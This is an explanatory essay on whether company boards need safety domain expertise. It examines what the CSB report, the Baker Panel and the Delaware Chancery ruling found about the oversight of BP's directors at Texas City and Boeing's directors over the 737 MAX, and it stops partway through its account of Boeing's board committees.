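# Safety expertise on company boards: what the BP Texas City and Boeing 737 MAX cases showed

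## The two disasters and the work of a board

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its management. Directors often come from finance, law, government or the top of other companies, and they need not know much about how their own company's plants or products can kill people. The 2005 explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 made investigators, judges and shareholders ask whether directors should know more about such dangers. In both cases, scrutiny extended beyond the operators and engineers to the directors. The same question now arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence, and these two cases left unusually full written records to learn from.

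### Texas City, 23 March 2005

The Texas City refinery, which BP acquired in its 1999 merger with Amoco, was the third-largest in the United States. The fullest account of the accident is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

That morning a crew was restarting a unit that makes gasoline components after a maintenance shutdown. The unit included a distillation tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall. Operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours and, contrary to the startup procedure, let none out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. Managers had known before the startup that the level transmitter was malfunctioning.

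The liquid then spilled into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down its side. Its weight roughly tripled the pressure at the bottom of the pipe, and three emergency relief valves opened for six minutes. They discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases, with a tall stack that opened straight into the air. A safer design sends the vapour to a flare, which burns it off. The drum dated from the 1950s, and neither Amoco nor BP had ever connected it to a flare.

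The drum filled up and liquid shot out of the stack, evaporating as it fell and forming a flammable cloud. An idling diesel pickup about 25 feet away most likely ignited the cloud. The explosions and fires at about 1:20 p.m. killed 15 people and injured 180 others. All the dead were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

The CSB thought that an explanation of the accident had to go beyond the operators, who had probably been working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The same stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP had also set a target of cutting the budget by 25 per cent in 1999 and by another 25 per cent in 2005, while much of the equipment was in disrepair. Control room operators don't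 make decisions of that kind, so the investigators followed them up to BP's headquarters in London and criticised the board's oversight.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

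Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift. MCAS responded to a high reading by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. But it relied on a single sensor. When that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily, and it could do so repeatedly, as the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives describes.

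A central finding of the Indonesian investigators' final report was that the Lion Air pilots didn't know how to respond quickly to such a malfunction because nobody had told them (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The investigators also found training and maintenance problems, and *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they identified nine contributing factors in all. So MCAS doesn't fully explain even the first crash.

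*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's announcement of its findings, blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is one party's account, but its engineering findings are consistent with what the Indonesian investigators had already found.

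### What directors do, and what they leave to others

A company's directors appoint the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, and delegate nearly everything else to management. BP's directors did not decide where to place trailers at the Texas City refinery, and nobody would expect Boeing's directors to review the code of MCAS. The board's remaining job is to monitor management. It does much of this through committees, small groups of directors who study one subject and report back to the rest. Most large companies have an audit committee to oversee the accounts, and some have a committee to oversee safety.

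The CSB cites the official Turnbull guidance, which already asked the boards of British companies such as BP to maintain a system of internal control that covers health and safety and to review at least once a year whether it works. This gives boards a duty to check the controls but doesn't require any board member to be able to operate them.

Directors learn most of what they know about safety from the managers they are supposed to be checking. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, found that managers at BP combined the refineries' figures at each level of reporting. By the time the formal reports reached the refining and marketing segment, which was still below the board, they no longer showed any refinery's performance separately. A director who read every page of such a report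 could not have picked out Texas City. She would have had to suspect that the averages concealed a problem and ask for the refinery's own figures.

A non-executive director is a board member who is not part of the company's management. American sources use the terms "outside" or "independent" director. Safety domain expertise is working knowledge of how the company's own technology can fail catastrophically and how to prevent it, such as knowing what happens when a refinery tower overfills or why an aircraft's flight-control system should not depend on one sensor. A distinguished career in another industry, even in engineering, may not provide this knowledge.

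The people who know most about a company's technology usually work for the company, or did until recently, so they are poorly placed to check its managers. People who are free to criticise management tend to come from elsewhere. Appointing a non-executive director with safety domain expertise is an attempt to get both knowledge and independence in one person.

### Why a low injury rate proved so little

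Refinery engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means designing, maintaining and operating the plant soundly to prevent rare, large accidents, such as fires, toxic releases and explosions like the one at Texas City.

A company can have a low injury rate and still be bad at preventing leaks and fires, as BP was at Texas City. When BP's chief executive for refining and marketing visited the refinery in July 2004, its managers told him that its injury rate was the "best ever". According to the CSB, the rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. But leaks and other losses of containment rose 52 per cent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Four months before the visit, a furnace pipe had ruptured and caused a fire that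 did $30 million of damage.

The way OSHA and BP counted injuries made this worse. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, leaves deaths out of its injury rate. BP included deaths in its own version but gave a death the same weight as any other injury. A reader of the injury rate would hardly have noticed that three workers died at the site in 2004.

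A company's injury rate can stay low while its process safety gets worse. The hazard in a fall is close to the worker, and the protections are fairly simple: training, guards on machinery and protective equipment. A process hazard sits inside pipes and vessels, behind many layers of protection such as alarms, relief valves, inspections and operating procedures. One layer can decay for years without hurting anybody because the others still hold. The Baker Panel warned that people can "forget to be afraid" and become complacent after years without an accident.

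To decide what to monitor, a board needs to distinguish lagging indicators from leading ones. Lagging indicators count harm already done, such as injuries. In process safety they also include leaks, because a leak means the containment has already failed. Leading indicators measure the state of the safeguards before an accident. The Baker Panel gives the example of the share of equipment overdue for inspection.

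Texas City had its own leading indicator, the share of process safety tasks that staff completed after reviews such as audits and investigations. Against a target of 90 per cent, the refinery reached 95 per cent in 2002 but only 79 per cent in 2004. Its process safety manager said that the rate had fallen since the measure dropped out of the bonus formula in 2003. This decline was visible before the explosion. Leading indicators cannot guarantee safety, however, because equipment can fail the day after it passes an inspection.

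BP's reliance on injury rates was common. American industry had accepted lagging indicators for personal safety but none for process safety, and a standard for refineries came only in April 2010, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* records. A BP director in 2004 therefore could not have obtained a single agreed measure of process safety. This only partly excuses BP, because its management was already monitoring overdue inspections and losses of containment, and a director who knew about such measures could have asked for them.

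"Process safety" is a term from refineries and chemical plants, and Boeing's nearest equivalent is the airworthiness of its aircraft. The lesson about measurement also applies to Boeing, because a factory can have very few injured workers and still deliver an aircraft with a dangerous design.

### How far to trust the documents

The documents about the two boards had quite different purposes and are not equally strong evidence.

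BP set up and paid for the Baker Panel after the CSB had urged it to commission and fund an independent panel. BP's funding is a reason for some caution, but probably not much, because the members included specialists in process safety and a union safety official, BP could comment only on factual accuracy, and the result was unflattering to the company. The larger limit is the panel's charter, under which it was not to "seek to affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event". The panel measured BP against excellence rather than the law. It could not compel anyone to hand over documents, did not interview people under oath, and said that it was not acting like a finder of fact in a court.

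The panel's criticism of BP's board describes a gap between the board and best practice, which is a much milder charge than negligence. The panel also wrote that it saw no sign of anyone acting in bad faith, but this does little to clear the directors, because the panel wasn't looking for bad faith. Its report is most informative on how BP's safety system worked across all five of the company's American refineries, for which the panel had about 341,000 pages of company documents, as well as interviews and a survey of the workforce.

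The CSB, by contrast, had to find out why one accident happened. It is an independent agency that cannot issue fines or citations (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025), so it had no penalty to justify. Its investigators held 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, tested the instruments and studied electronic data from five years of earlier startups. This is about as good as evidence gets on physical events, such as whether a level transmitter gave a false reading. The CSB's conclusions about the board need more care, because nobody can rerun the years before 2005 with different directors. The claim that better oversight would have prevented the explosion is a judgement by experienced people, and a single accident cannot prove it.

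The main document on Boeing's directors is a ruling of 7 September 2021 by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies incorporated in that state. The ruling came in a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf, often against its own directors. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must first ask the board to bring it, unless asking would be futile, for instance because the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

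The court let the claims against Boeing's directors go ahead, but it did not decide whether they were true. The case was at the pleading stage, the start of a lawsuit, when the court takes the plaintiffs' well-pleaded allegations as true and decides only whether the case may go on. No director had testified. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, in *Boeing*, a law-firm memorandum on the ruling, give the test as whether it was "reasonably conceivable" that the directors had failed in their duty.

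The ruling is stronger evidence than a bare accusation, however, because the shareholders had used their right to inspect company records before they sued. Boeing gave them over 44,100 documents, totaling more than 630,000 pages. If something that would have helped the directors was missing from those records, the court could assume that it did not exist. Where a meeting had no minutes, or the minutes did not mention aircraft safety, the court concluded that the directors had not discussed it. This is a sensible rule for the start of a lawsuit, since the company keeps the minutes, but it is a less reliable way to establish what happened, because directors sometimes discuss things that go unrecorded. Only a trial would have revealed any such discussions.

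The Boeing suit was settled before trial. A settlement is weak evidence of what happened, because each side weighs the price against the cost and risk of going on, and both can decide to settle whether or not the allegations are true. Similarly, after the Texas City explosion, BP paid a $21 million fine, then a record, to settle more than 300 violations alleged by OSHA. BP also promised changes, including hiring an outside process safety expert, but the agreement does not show which of the alleged violations would have held up before a judge.

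None of these documents settles by itself whether the two boards lacked knowledge, information or effort, and each problem calls for a different remedy. If the directors could not understand the dangers, the company needs directors with safety expertise. If they would have understood but the warnings never reached them, it needs better reporting, and an expert on the board might be as unaware of the dangers as everyone else. If they could have found out and did not try, neither a new director nor a new report will do much good until the board starts asking about safety.

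## What two investigations found about BP's board

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, released its report on 16 January 2007, and the CSB approved its own on 20 March. The CSB found that nobody on BP's board had a background in process safety, a finding often credited to the Baker Panel. The panel's finding was about the directors' actions rather than their knowledge. It found that the board had not made sure that BP's management ran a working system for process safety.

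### The CSB's case against the directors

The CSB extended its investigation to BP's board because it followed the model of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The Columbia investigators had warned that many inquiries stop after finding the part that broke and the person closest to it, and that the response is then to repair the part and retrain the person.

BP's board had a safety committee, the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. But the CSB wrote that no director had "designated health and safety leadership responsibilities" and that none had "a background in refinery operations or process safety".

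Having no director responsible for safety and having none with a relevant background are separate gaps. The other directors expect the one with designated responsibility to ask about safety, but that person could be an accountant. Someone who once ran a refinery would understand the answers but might have no particular duty to ask. The CSB's list of main findings, at the front of its report, mentions only that no director was responsible for checking how well BP's programmes for preventing major accidents performed. The missing background gets half a sentence deep inside the report, which is 335 pages long according to EHS Today's *CSB Approves BP Report in Unanimous Vote* (2007). Even so, the CSB's recommendation asked for a director with that background.

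The idea of a designated director came from Britain. In 2001 the Health and Safety Commission, which governed the country's workplace safety regulator, published voluntary guidance recommending that every board appoint one of its members as "health and safety director". BP had a particular reason to know about this guidance, because the regulator referred directors to it in a report on the company's Grangemouth complex in Scotland. In 2000 the complex had a power failure, a ruptured steam main and a fire within two weeks. Nobody was seriously hurt, which the regulator put down to good fortune. In the report, the regulator also reminded directors of their responsibility for controlling major accident hazards.

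BP's home regulator had publicly prompted it about one of its own plants, yet by the CSB's account BP still had no such director. The guidance, as the CSB quotes it, calls for a responsible director but does not require that director to be an expert. The safety-culture expert James Reason, whom the CSB also cites, stresses responsibility too. The demand for refinery experience seems to be the CSB's own addition. It may well be a good idea, but BP's directors were not ignoring an established standard when they did without it.

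The CSB thought oversight by executives and the board mattered more at BP than it might have elsewhere, because BP had left so much of safety to its refineries. The company had one refinery in North America in 1998 and five in 2000, after it had merged with Amoco and bought ARCO. It replaced both companies' central safety systems with a decentralised one and disbanded Amoco's central process safety group. Each refinery's management then handled most process safety matters itself, and according to the CSB neither the executives nor the board effectively oversaw the risk of a major accident.

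#### The 2005 budget cut

The CSB's most concrete criticism is that in late 2004 the leaders of BP's refining business set Texas City a "challenge" to cut its 2005 budget by 25 per cent. The first proposals cut capital spending, including money for legal compliance, health and safety, and keeping the plant safe to run. The refinery's manager objected that the cuts were too deep and got less than half of the money restored.

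In February 2005 two senior refining executives visited Houston, where the refinery's managers gave them a presentation on the three deaths of the previous year, the backlog of process safety tasks and the poor state of the equipment. It included slides from "Safety Reality", a talk about the refinery's history of fatal accidents that the managers had given to their supervisors. It also included the results of a survey by the Telos Group, a consultancy that had questioned 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The managers asked the executives to restore another $41 million in the following year's budget. A business plan dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

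A BP vice-president for health and safety in refining said, in the record the CSB's investigators used, that executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City. They held back because the injury rate had improved.

This is strong evidence against BP's refining executives but much weaker evidence against its directors. The CSB wrote that the chief executive and the board "did not exercise effective safety oversight", and added that the decisions to cut budgets came from the highest levels of the company. But its detailed account of the 2005 cut mentions only refining executives and refinery managers, and identifies no director who ordered the cut, approved it or knew of it. A board can still be at fault for not knowing about such a cut, but that is a different fault from ordering one.

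The CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, made broader claims than this evidence supports. On the day the Baker Panel reported, the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* placed the failure at the top of the company, where she said safety culture "is created". On 19 March she told a meeting of refiners that BP's executives and its board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and information about process risks, Claims Journal (2007) reported. She did not say whether the directors never got the audits, which would be a reporting problem, or got them and did nothing, which would be worse.

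#### One more director

The CSB's five members approved the report unanimously. At the news conference that day, the agency spoke of a "broken safety culture" at BP (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* quotes a recommendation that BP's board appoint "an additional non-executive member" with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety". The recommendation also asked the board to put this person on the ethics and environment committee.

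This wording limited BP's choice. "Additional" meant that BP would add a seat and keep its existing directors. "Non-executive" ruled out promoting the head of refining. The candidate needed expertise and experience in both running refineries and preventing major accidents, so a professor of chemical engineering might not have qualified. The seat on the committee mattered because the committee received the company's safety reports. An expert elsewhere on the board would have heard mostly the committee's summary.

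But the CSB did not ask BP to give the new director the designated responsibility, even though it had listed the lack of it among its main findings. It also asked nothing of the other directors, who could have left safety to the expert. The CSB partly made up for this by calling on BP's senior executives, in its news release on the report, to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety performance, both of which would give any director more information.

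BP disagreed with some of the CSB's findings and conclusions. The statement about the directors' backgrounds is the easiest part of the report to check, since directors' careers are public. The claims about what caused the explosion are easier to contest, and BP had good reason to contest them because it faced lawsuits. But the CSB later recorded that BP agreed with the "spirit" of the recommendation.

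### How the Baker Panel worked

The Baker Panel's job was to assess BP's oversight of safety and its safety culture at all five of its American refineries, and to recommend improvements. Under its charter, the panel could not assign blame or duplicate the CSB's search for the root causes of the explosion. BP's group chief executive, John Browne, commissioned the panel and appointed its eleven members under authority delegated by the board. The charter required members to have no material ties to BP, but Browne's own performance was partly at issue.

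In 2006 the panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. No BP lawyer or union representative attended the interviews with hourly workers, and the staff promised not to share the workers' comments with the company. BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers, including Browne and John Manzoni, the chief executive for refining and marketing. The panel thought both groups had been candid, but a manager with a company lawyer beside him, during litigation over 15 deaths, was less free to talk than an hourly worker speaking anonymously. The panel's evidence about conditions on the refinery floor is therefore probably better than its evidence about senior management.

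Teams of five or six outside engineers spent two weeks at each of four refineries, checking BP's practices against federal rules, industry guidance and the company's own standards. At Texas City, the panel relied on an audit by another firm, which BP had hired under its settlement with OSHA, but reserved the right to send its own engineers to observe. The panel wanted to know whether the refineries followed their safety systems or merely had what it called "paper systems".

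At the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, the engineers found a hazard so serious that they reported it to management at once. The problem was with rupture disks, thin metal seals below the relief valves on a tower. A disk bursts when the pressure beneath it exceeds the pressure above it by a set amount, so pressure trapped between the disk and the valve can stop it from bursting when it should. Operators checked the space between each disk and its valve every quarter. For two years they had recorded too much pressure at seven of the eight disks every time, but nobody had acted on the readings.

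The panel also surveyed the workforce in May 2006. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72 per cent) responded anonymously to 65 statements about process safety. Among operators, 29 per cent at Texas City and 27 per cent at Toledo, Ohio, disagreed that workers learn the results of investigations into accidents and near misses, compared with only 3 per cent at Cherry Point in Washington state. The panel treated disagreement of around 20 per cent or more as a reason for concern. No other company had used the same survey, so the results show which of BP's refineries had the weaker culture but not whether BP was worse than its competitors.

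The panel never met BP's board. It received a presentation on the board from the company secretary, copies of the yearly reports to the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, and parts of some of that committee's minutes, and it asked executives about the board's oversight. About 44,000 of the pages it reviewed came from BP's corporate offices, compared with 175,000 from Texas City alone. This evidence was enough to establish what management had told the directors, but it was a weak basis for judging how they thought about safety.

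### What the committee read, 1999 to 2005

According to the Baker Panel, the yearly report to the committee was compiled in four stages in 2006. Each refinery manager wrote an annual report on health, safety, security and the environment. The refining division combined what it considered relevant into one report on all BP's refineries worldwide. The division covering both refining and marketing then combined this with reports from its other businesses. Finally, headquarters staff summarised the performance of the whole company, including oil fields and chemical plants, for the committee.

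Once the figures were first combined, they no longer showed each refinery separately. The committee might still hear about a particular serious accident, but it would not see a slow decline at one refinery.

The panel reviewed the committee's reports for 1999 to 2005 and described those from 2000 onwards in most detail. They were not uniformly reassuring.

| Report for | What managers warned of | What they said they would do | What they reported on injuries |
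|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Three serious incidents at Grangemouth; process safety among three key risks; a shortage of safety resources | Write a company-wide process safety standard | Deaths down 38 per cent, injuries causing days off work down 17 per cent |
| 2001 | A "high risk" of process equipment failing; a major outage at Texas City | Apply new standards for process safety and major incidents | Among the best quarter of the industry |
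| 2002 | Leaks of hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, at three refineries; incomplete adoption of company standards | Monitor overdue inspections and losses of containment | Injuries causing days off work down 20 per cent |
| 2003 | A fire at Texas City and an accident in Egypt, both put down to old process safety failings | Strengthen the process safety standard | Injury performance better by 16 per cent |
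| 2004 | "Widespread tolerance" of people breaking basic safety rules, with no real improvement on 2003 | Improve compliance programmes worldwide | Injury performance better by 6 per cent |
| 2005 | More breaches of internal standards; poor tracking of unfinished work | Introduce a more rigorous management system | In line with BP's improving trend, leaving out Texas City |

The injury results kept improving while the warnings hardly changed. Management responded to each warning, usually with a new standard or programme, and reported the following year that sites were not fully applying the standards. The panel noted that substantially the same weaknesses appeared every year from 2002 to 2004, and concluded that management's response had not worked. The directors are unlikely to have received the 2004 report long before the explosion in March 2005, but they had the earlier ones.

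In the report for 2003, managers told the committee that the greatest risks in process plants came from releases of toxic materials and highly flammable gases or liquids. They said their greatest concern was the possible effect on nearby communities and on people in "occupied buildings". The people who died at Texas City were in and around occupied trailers. The committee had therefore read an accurate description of this kind of accident, but it had not read that any one refinery was especially likely to have one.

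In the report for 2002, management promised to monitor the percentage of planned inspections that were overdue and the number of losses of containment. Together, these figures would have given the directors a rough measure of process safety that did not depend on injuries, but none of the later reports discussed BP's performance on either. The next report instead gave injury rates and yearly totals of serious incidents. The panel objected that such totals are a poor measure of process safety from one year to the next because the accidents are so rare.

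The missing figures would have shown that between 2002 and 2004 losses of containment rose at Toledo and Texas City, and overdue inspections rose at Whiting. The panel could not determine whether BP's executives had not received these numbers or had not understood them. But a director did not need engineering training to notice that a promised figure was missing the following year.

The CSB and the panel don't quite agree on how much the directors heard about Texas City. The CSB wrote that safety reports to senior executives and the board omitted the refinery's three major accidents. Yet the committee's report for 2003, as excerpted by the panel, refers to a fire at the refinery in the first quarter of 2004, which must be the $30 million furnace fire. The two bodies may have been describing different documents, since the CSB was writing about reports under BP's internal safety framework and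 the panel about the annual reports to the committee. In any case, the directors had read about the 2001 outage at Texas City and at least one of the later fires.

BP's executives had other warnings about the system. In 2000 an outside consultant found that BP was good at planning and carrying out its safety and environmental programmes but weak at measuring and reviewing the results. In 2003 the same firm reported progress but judged BP's American systems less developed than those of its competitors, partly because management had not asked for results on legal compliance. These conclusions went to a meeting of the group chief executive in June 2003. The consultant was mostly concerned with compliance, not process safety specifically, so BP could have fixed every problem it raised and still had a dangerous refinery. But the panel later found the same weakness in process safety, where BP also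 did not check whether its programmes worked.

The panel admitted that it was reading these reports with hindsight. It credited management with acting on safety every year and described the failure as a "systemic breakdown" across many levels of the company that could not be traced to a single moment or person. This is plausible, but one would also expect it from a panel whose charter did not allow it to apportion responsibility.

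### The finding on the board, and seven practices

The Baker Panel made separate findings about BP's executives and its directors. It found that the executives either did not receive information about process safety problems at particular refineries or "did not effectively respond" to what they received. Neither they nor the managers in charge of refining had ensured that BP put an effective process safety system in place at its five American refineries.

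The panel formally found that the board "has not ensured, as a best practice," that management had implemented "an integrated, comprehensive, and effective process safety management system" for the five refineries. It included the words "as a best practice" deliberately, and said outright that it did not believe the board had broken any legal duty. It also did not apply its "either did not receive or did not respond" finding to the board, although Merritt did so in her speech two months later.

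BP's directors had delegated the running of the company to the chief executive within written limits, two of which dealt with safety. One required him to consider how an action's health, safety and environmental consequences would affect long-term shareholder value. The other forbade him to let people work in unsafe conditions. The committee was supposed to check that he stayed within these limits, and did so largely by reading what management wrote.

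The panel saw the difficulty in this. If management has no effective system for process safety, it cannot give the board reliable reports about process safety, and the panel asked how the board could then have overseen anything. Its answer was a list of seven practices, which it suggested that BP's board consider as possible guidelines:

1. Director competence: every director clearly understands the company's main process safety issues and keeps learning about them.
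2. Roles and responsibilities: all directors know their legal responsibilities and their part in overseeing process safety, and at least one has the extra job of challenging how the board does it.
3. Culture, standards and values: the board takes ownership of the main issues, sets the tone and encourages people to speak openly.
4. Strategic implications: the board understands the risks, including market pressures that could erode standards, and has a strategy for dealing with them.
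5. Performance management: the board sets targets based on leading and lagging indicators and rewards senior executives for meeting them, with non-executive directors helping to design the rewards.
6. Internal controls: the board makes sure that managers control the risks and that others can challenge both their systems and their results.
7. Organisational structures: the board makes process safety part of the work of its main committees or creates a committee for it.

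The panel took these seven practices from a 2006 report on occupational health and safety, written for the British regulator, and replaced "occupational health and safety" with "process safety" throughout. This is an odd way to set a standard, since the panel insisted elsewhere that personal safety and process safety are different. Most of the practices still apply after the change because they concern how a board organises its work. The first is harder to transfer because process safety is harder to learn. Most directors can understand how people fall off ladders, but understanding why a refinery should not release flammable vapour through an open stack takes much more study, and the panel did not say how much would be enough.

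Director competence, the first practice on the panel's list, is the closest to the CSB's recommendation on expertise. But the panel wanted every director to have some understanding of process safety, while the CSB wanted one director to have a great deal. A board of generalists who had each taken a serious course in process safety could satisfy the panel without including the expert the CSB wanted. BP could also have appointed that expert and left the other directors as uninformed as before, which would have met the CSB's recommendation but not the panel's.

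The second practice, by contrast, closely resembles the designated responsibility that the CSB found missing. Both bodies drew on British guidance, so they did not reach this agreement entirely independently.

### Recommendations 3 and 9

The panel made ten formal recommendations. In the third, "Process Safety Knowledge and Expertise", it asked BP to make sure that executive management, the managers in charge of refining, and all workers and contractors at its American refineries have an appropriate level of process safety knowledge. The detailed commentary covers groups from refining executives to chemists and contract workers, but not the board, and discusses matters such as a training curriculum and lessons in how to find the root causes of an accident. Someone who read only the title could mistake this recommendation for the source of the claim about BP's directors.

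This recommendation follows from the panel's finding that BP never effectively defined how much process safety knowledge its executives and refinery managers needed. Gaps in their knowledge could matter more than any gap on the board, because they decided which information was relevant enough to pass upwards. An executive who does not understand why overdue inspections are dangerous may leave them out of a report without meaning to hide anything.

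The Baker Panel addressed the board's own role in recommendation 9, on monitoring. It asked the directors to monitor how BP carried out all ten recommendations and how safely the refineries ran. They were to engage an independent monitor for at least five years, who would report to them annually. BP was to give the monitor the expertise in process safety, corporate culture and refining that the work required, and the board was to set up a process to protect the monitor's independence and to publish the annual reports.

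The monitor would report directly to the board, bypassing the chain of summaries. For the first time, the directors would have an account of their refineries that BP's management had not written. But the monitor's task was to check progress on the panel's ten recommendations, so a new danger that none of them covered could fall outside it. A yearly report would also be slow to reveal such a danger.

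The panel addressed board-level expertise most directly in its commentary on recommendation 9. It wrote that, to monitor the refineries effectively, the board "may determine that it needs additional process safety resources and/or expertise". The directors, it said, should work out what they needed to challenge the performance management reported. The panel was acknowledging that a board can know too little to question its managers. But this was a suggestion about the future that left the decision to the directors, and they could follow it by hiring an adviser instead of appointing a new director.

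Two more recommendations would have changed what the directors read. Under the second recommendation, BP was to report overdue safety work to the board. Under the seventh, it was to develop leading and lagging indicators within six months, with the board's involvement, and report each refinery's trends to the directors. If BP had done this in 2002, the committee would have seen the figures that management promised that year and then left out.

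BP could have carried out all ten of the panel's recommendations without changing its board's membership, but the CSB's recommendation required a new director.

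## The Delaware ruling on Boeing's board

The CSB and the Baker Panel both had views on how a good board would oversee process safety. The Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide only whether Boeing's shareholders had solid grounds for claiming that the directors had made no honest effort to oversee the safety of its aircraft. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled on 7 September 2021 that the shareholders did have such grounds (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn 2021). She did not have to decide how much the directors ought to have known about aircraft.

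### Carelessness and bad faith

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which means making decisions with reasonable attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting honestly in its interests. Delaware allows companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies do, but they cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders who want directors to pay for a disaster therefore have to accuse them of bad faith, and foolishness or incompetence alone does not amount to that.

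This accusation usually takes the form of a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case. Caremark International was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. The judge, William Allen, thought the claim was weak and approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for informing them of lawbreaking. Only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show bad faith. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

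The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked. The court placed oversight under the duty of loyalty and described two ways in which directors can fail. They may have "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or they may have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a red flag (a warning that reaches them and clearly calls for action). In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job.

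A director acts in bad faith if she understands that a faulty sensor could bring down an aircraft and keeps quiet because a delay would be expensive. If she reads a report about the sensor, misunderstands it and does nothing, she has been careless, perhaps grossly so, but has not acted in bad faith. The case is harder if she never arranged to receive any safety reports, and Delaware judges will then infer bad faith only when the neglect is so complete that she must have known about it. Zurn (2026) dismissed a later suit over a different Boeing accident in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, stressing that even gross negligence is not enough and that an "inadequate or flawed effort" is very different from conscious disregard.

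After *Stone*, directors could often defend themselves by pointing to whatever compliance system their company had. The Delaware Supreme Court weakened that defence in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. Three people died. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's case brief for law students, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The shareholder who sued said that the minutes of that year's board meetings never mentioned the reports. A lower court dismissed his suit, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine, as Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reports.

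Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food regulations and that its managers had safety procedures. The court replied that none of this showed the board itself was monitoring food safety. The board had no committee for food safety and no schedule for discussing it, and it did not require managers to report on it. For a company that only makes ice cream, food safety is a mission-critical risk, one so central to the business that the board has to monitor it. The court left directors "great discretion" to design a monitoring system that suited their company, but required them to make a good-faith effort to have one.

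Most Caremark claims fail, usually before any director has testified. One reason is that shareholders must plead specific facts about individual directors to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. General accusations, which can be enough to start an ordinary lawsuit, are not sufficient. The facts must suggest that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or cannot judge the claim impartially for some other reason, and the court initially presumes that directors act in good faith. Zurn called the task "extremely difficult" but found that Boeing's shareholders had managed it.

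### What Boeing's board had not set up

Two public pension funds led the suit: the New York State Common Retirement Fund, with about 1.19 million Boeing shares, and the Fire and Police Pension Association of Colorado, with about 9,000. They accused the directors of both failures described in *Stone*. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the funds alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored red flags between the two crashes.

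From 2011 until August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, for audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and governance and nominations. None of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The directors answered that the Audit Committee handled risk, and its charter did require it to discuss risk assessment with management and to hear about compliance every year. But Zurn looked at what the committee had done, and it had spent its time mostly on financial risks. Its yearly compliance updates did not cover aircraft safety, and neither did the board's discussions of audit plans in 2014 and 2017. From the 737 MAX's development to its grounding, the Audit Committee never used the word "safety" about the aircraft or asked for a presentation on aircraft safety.

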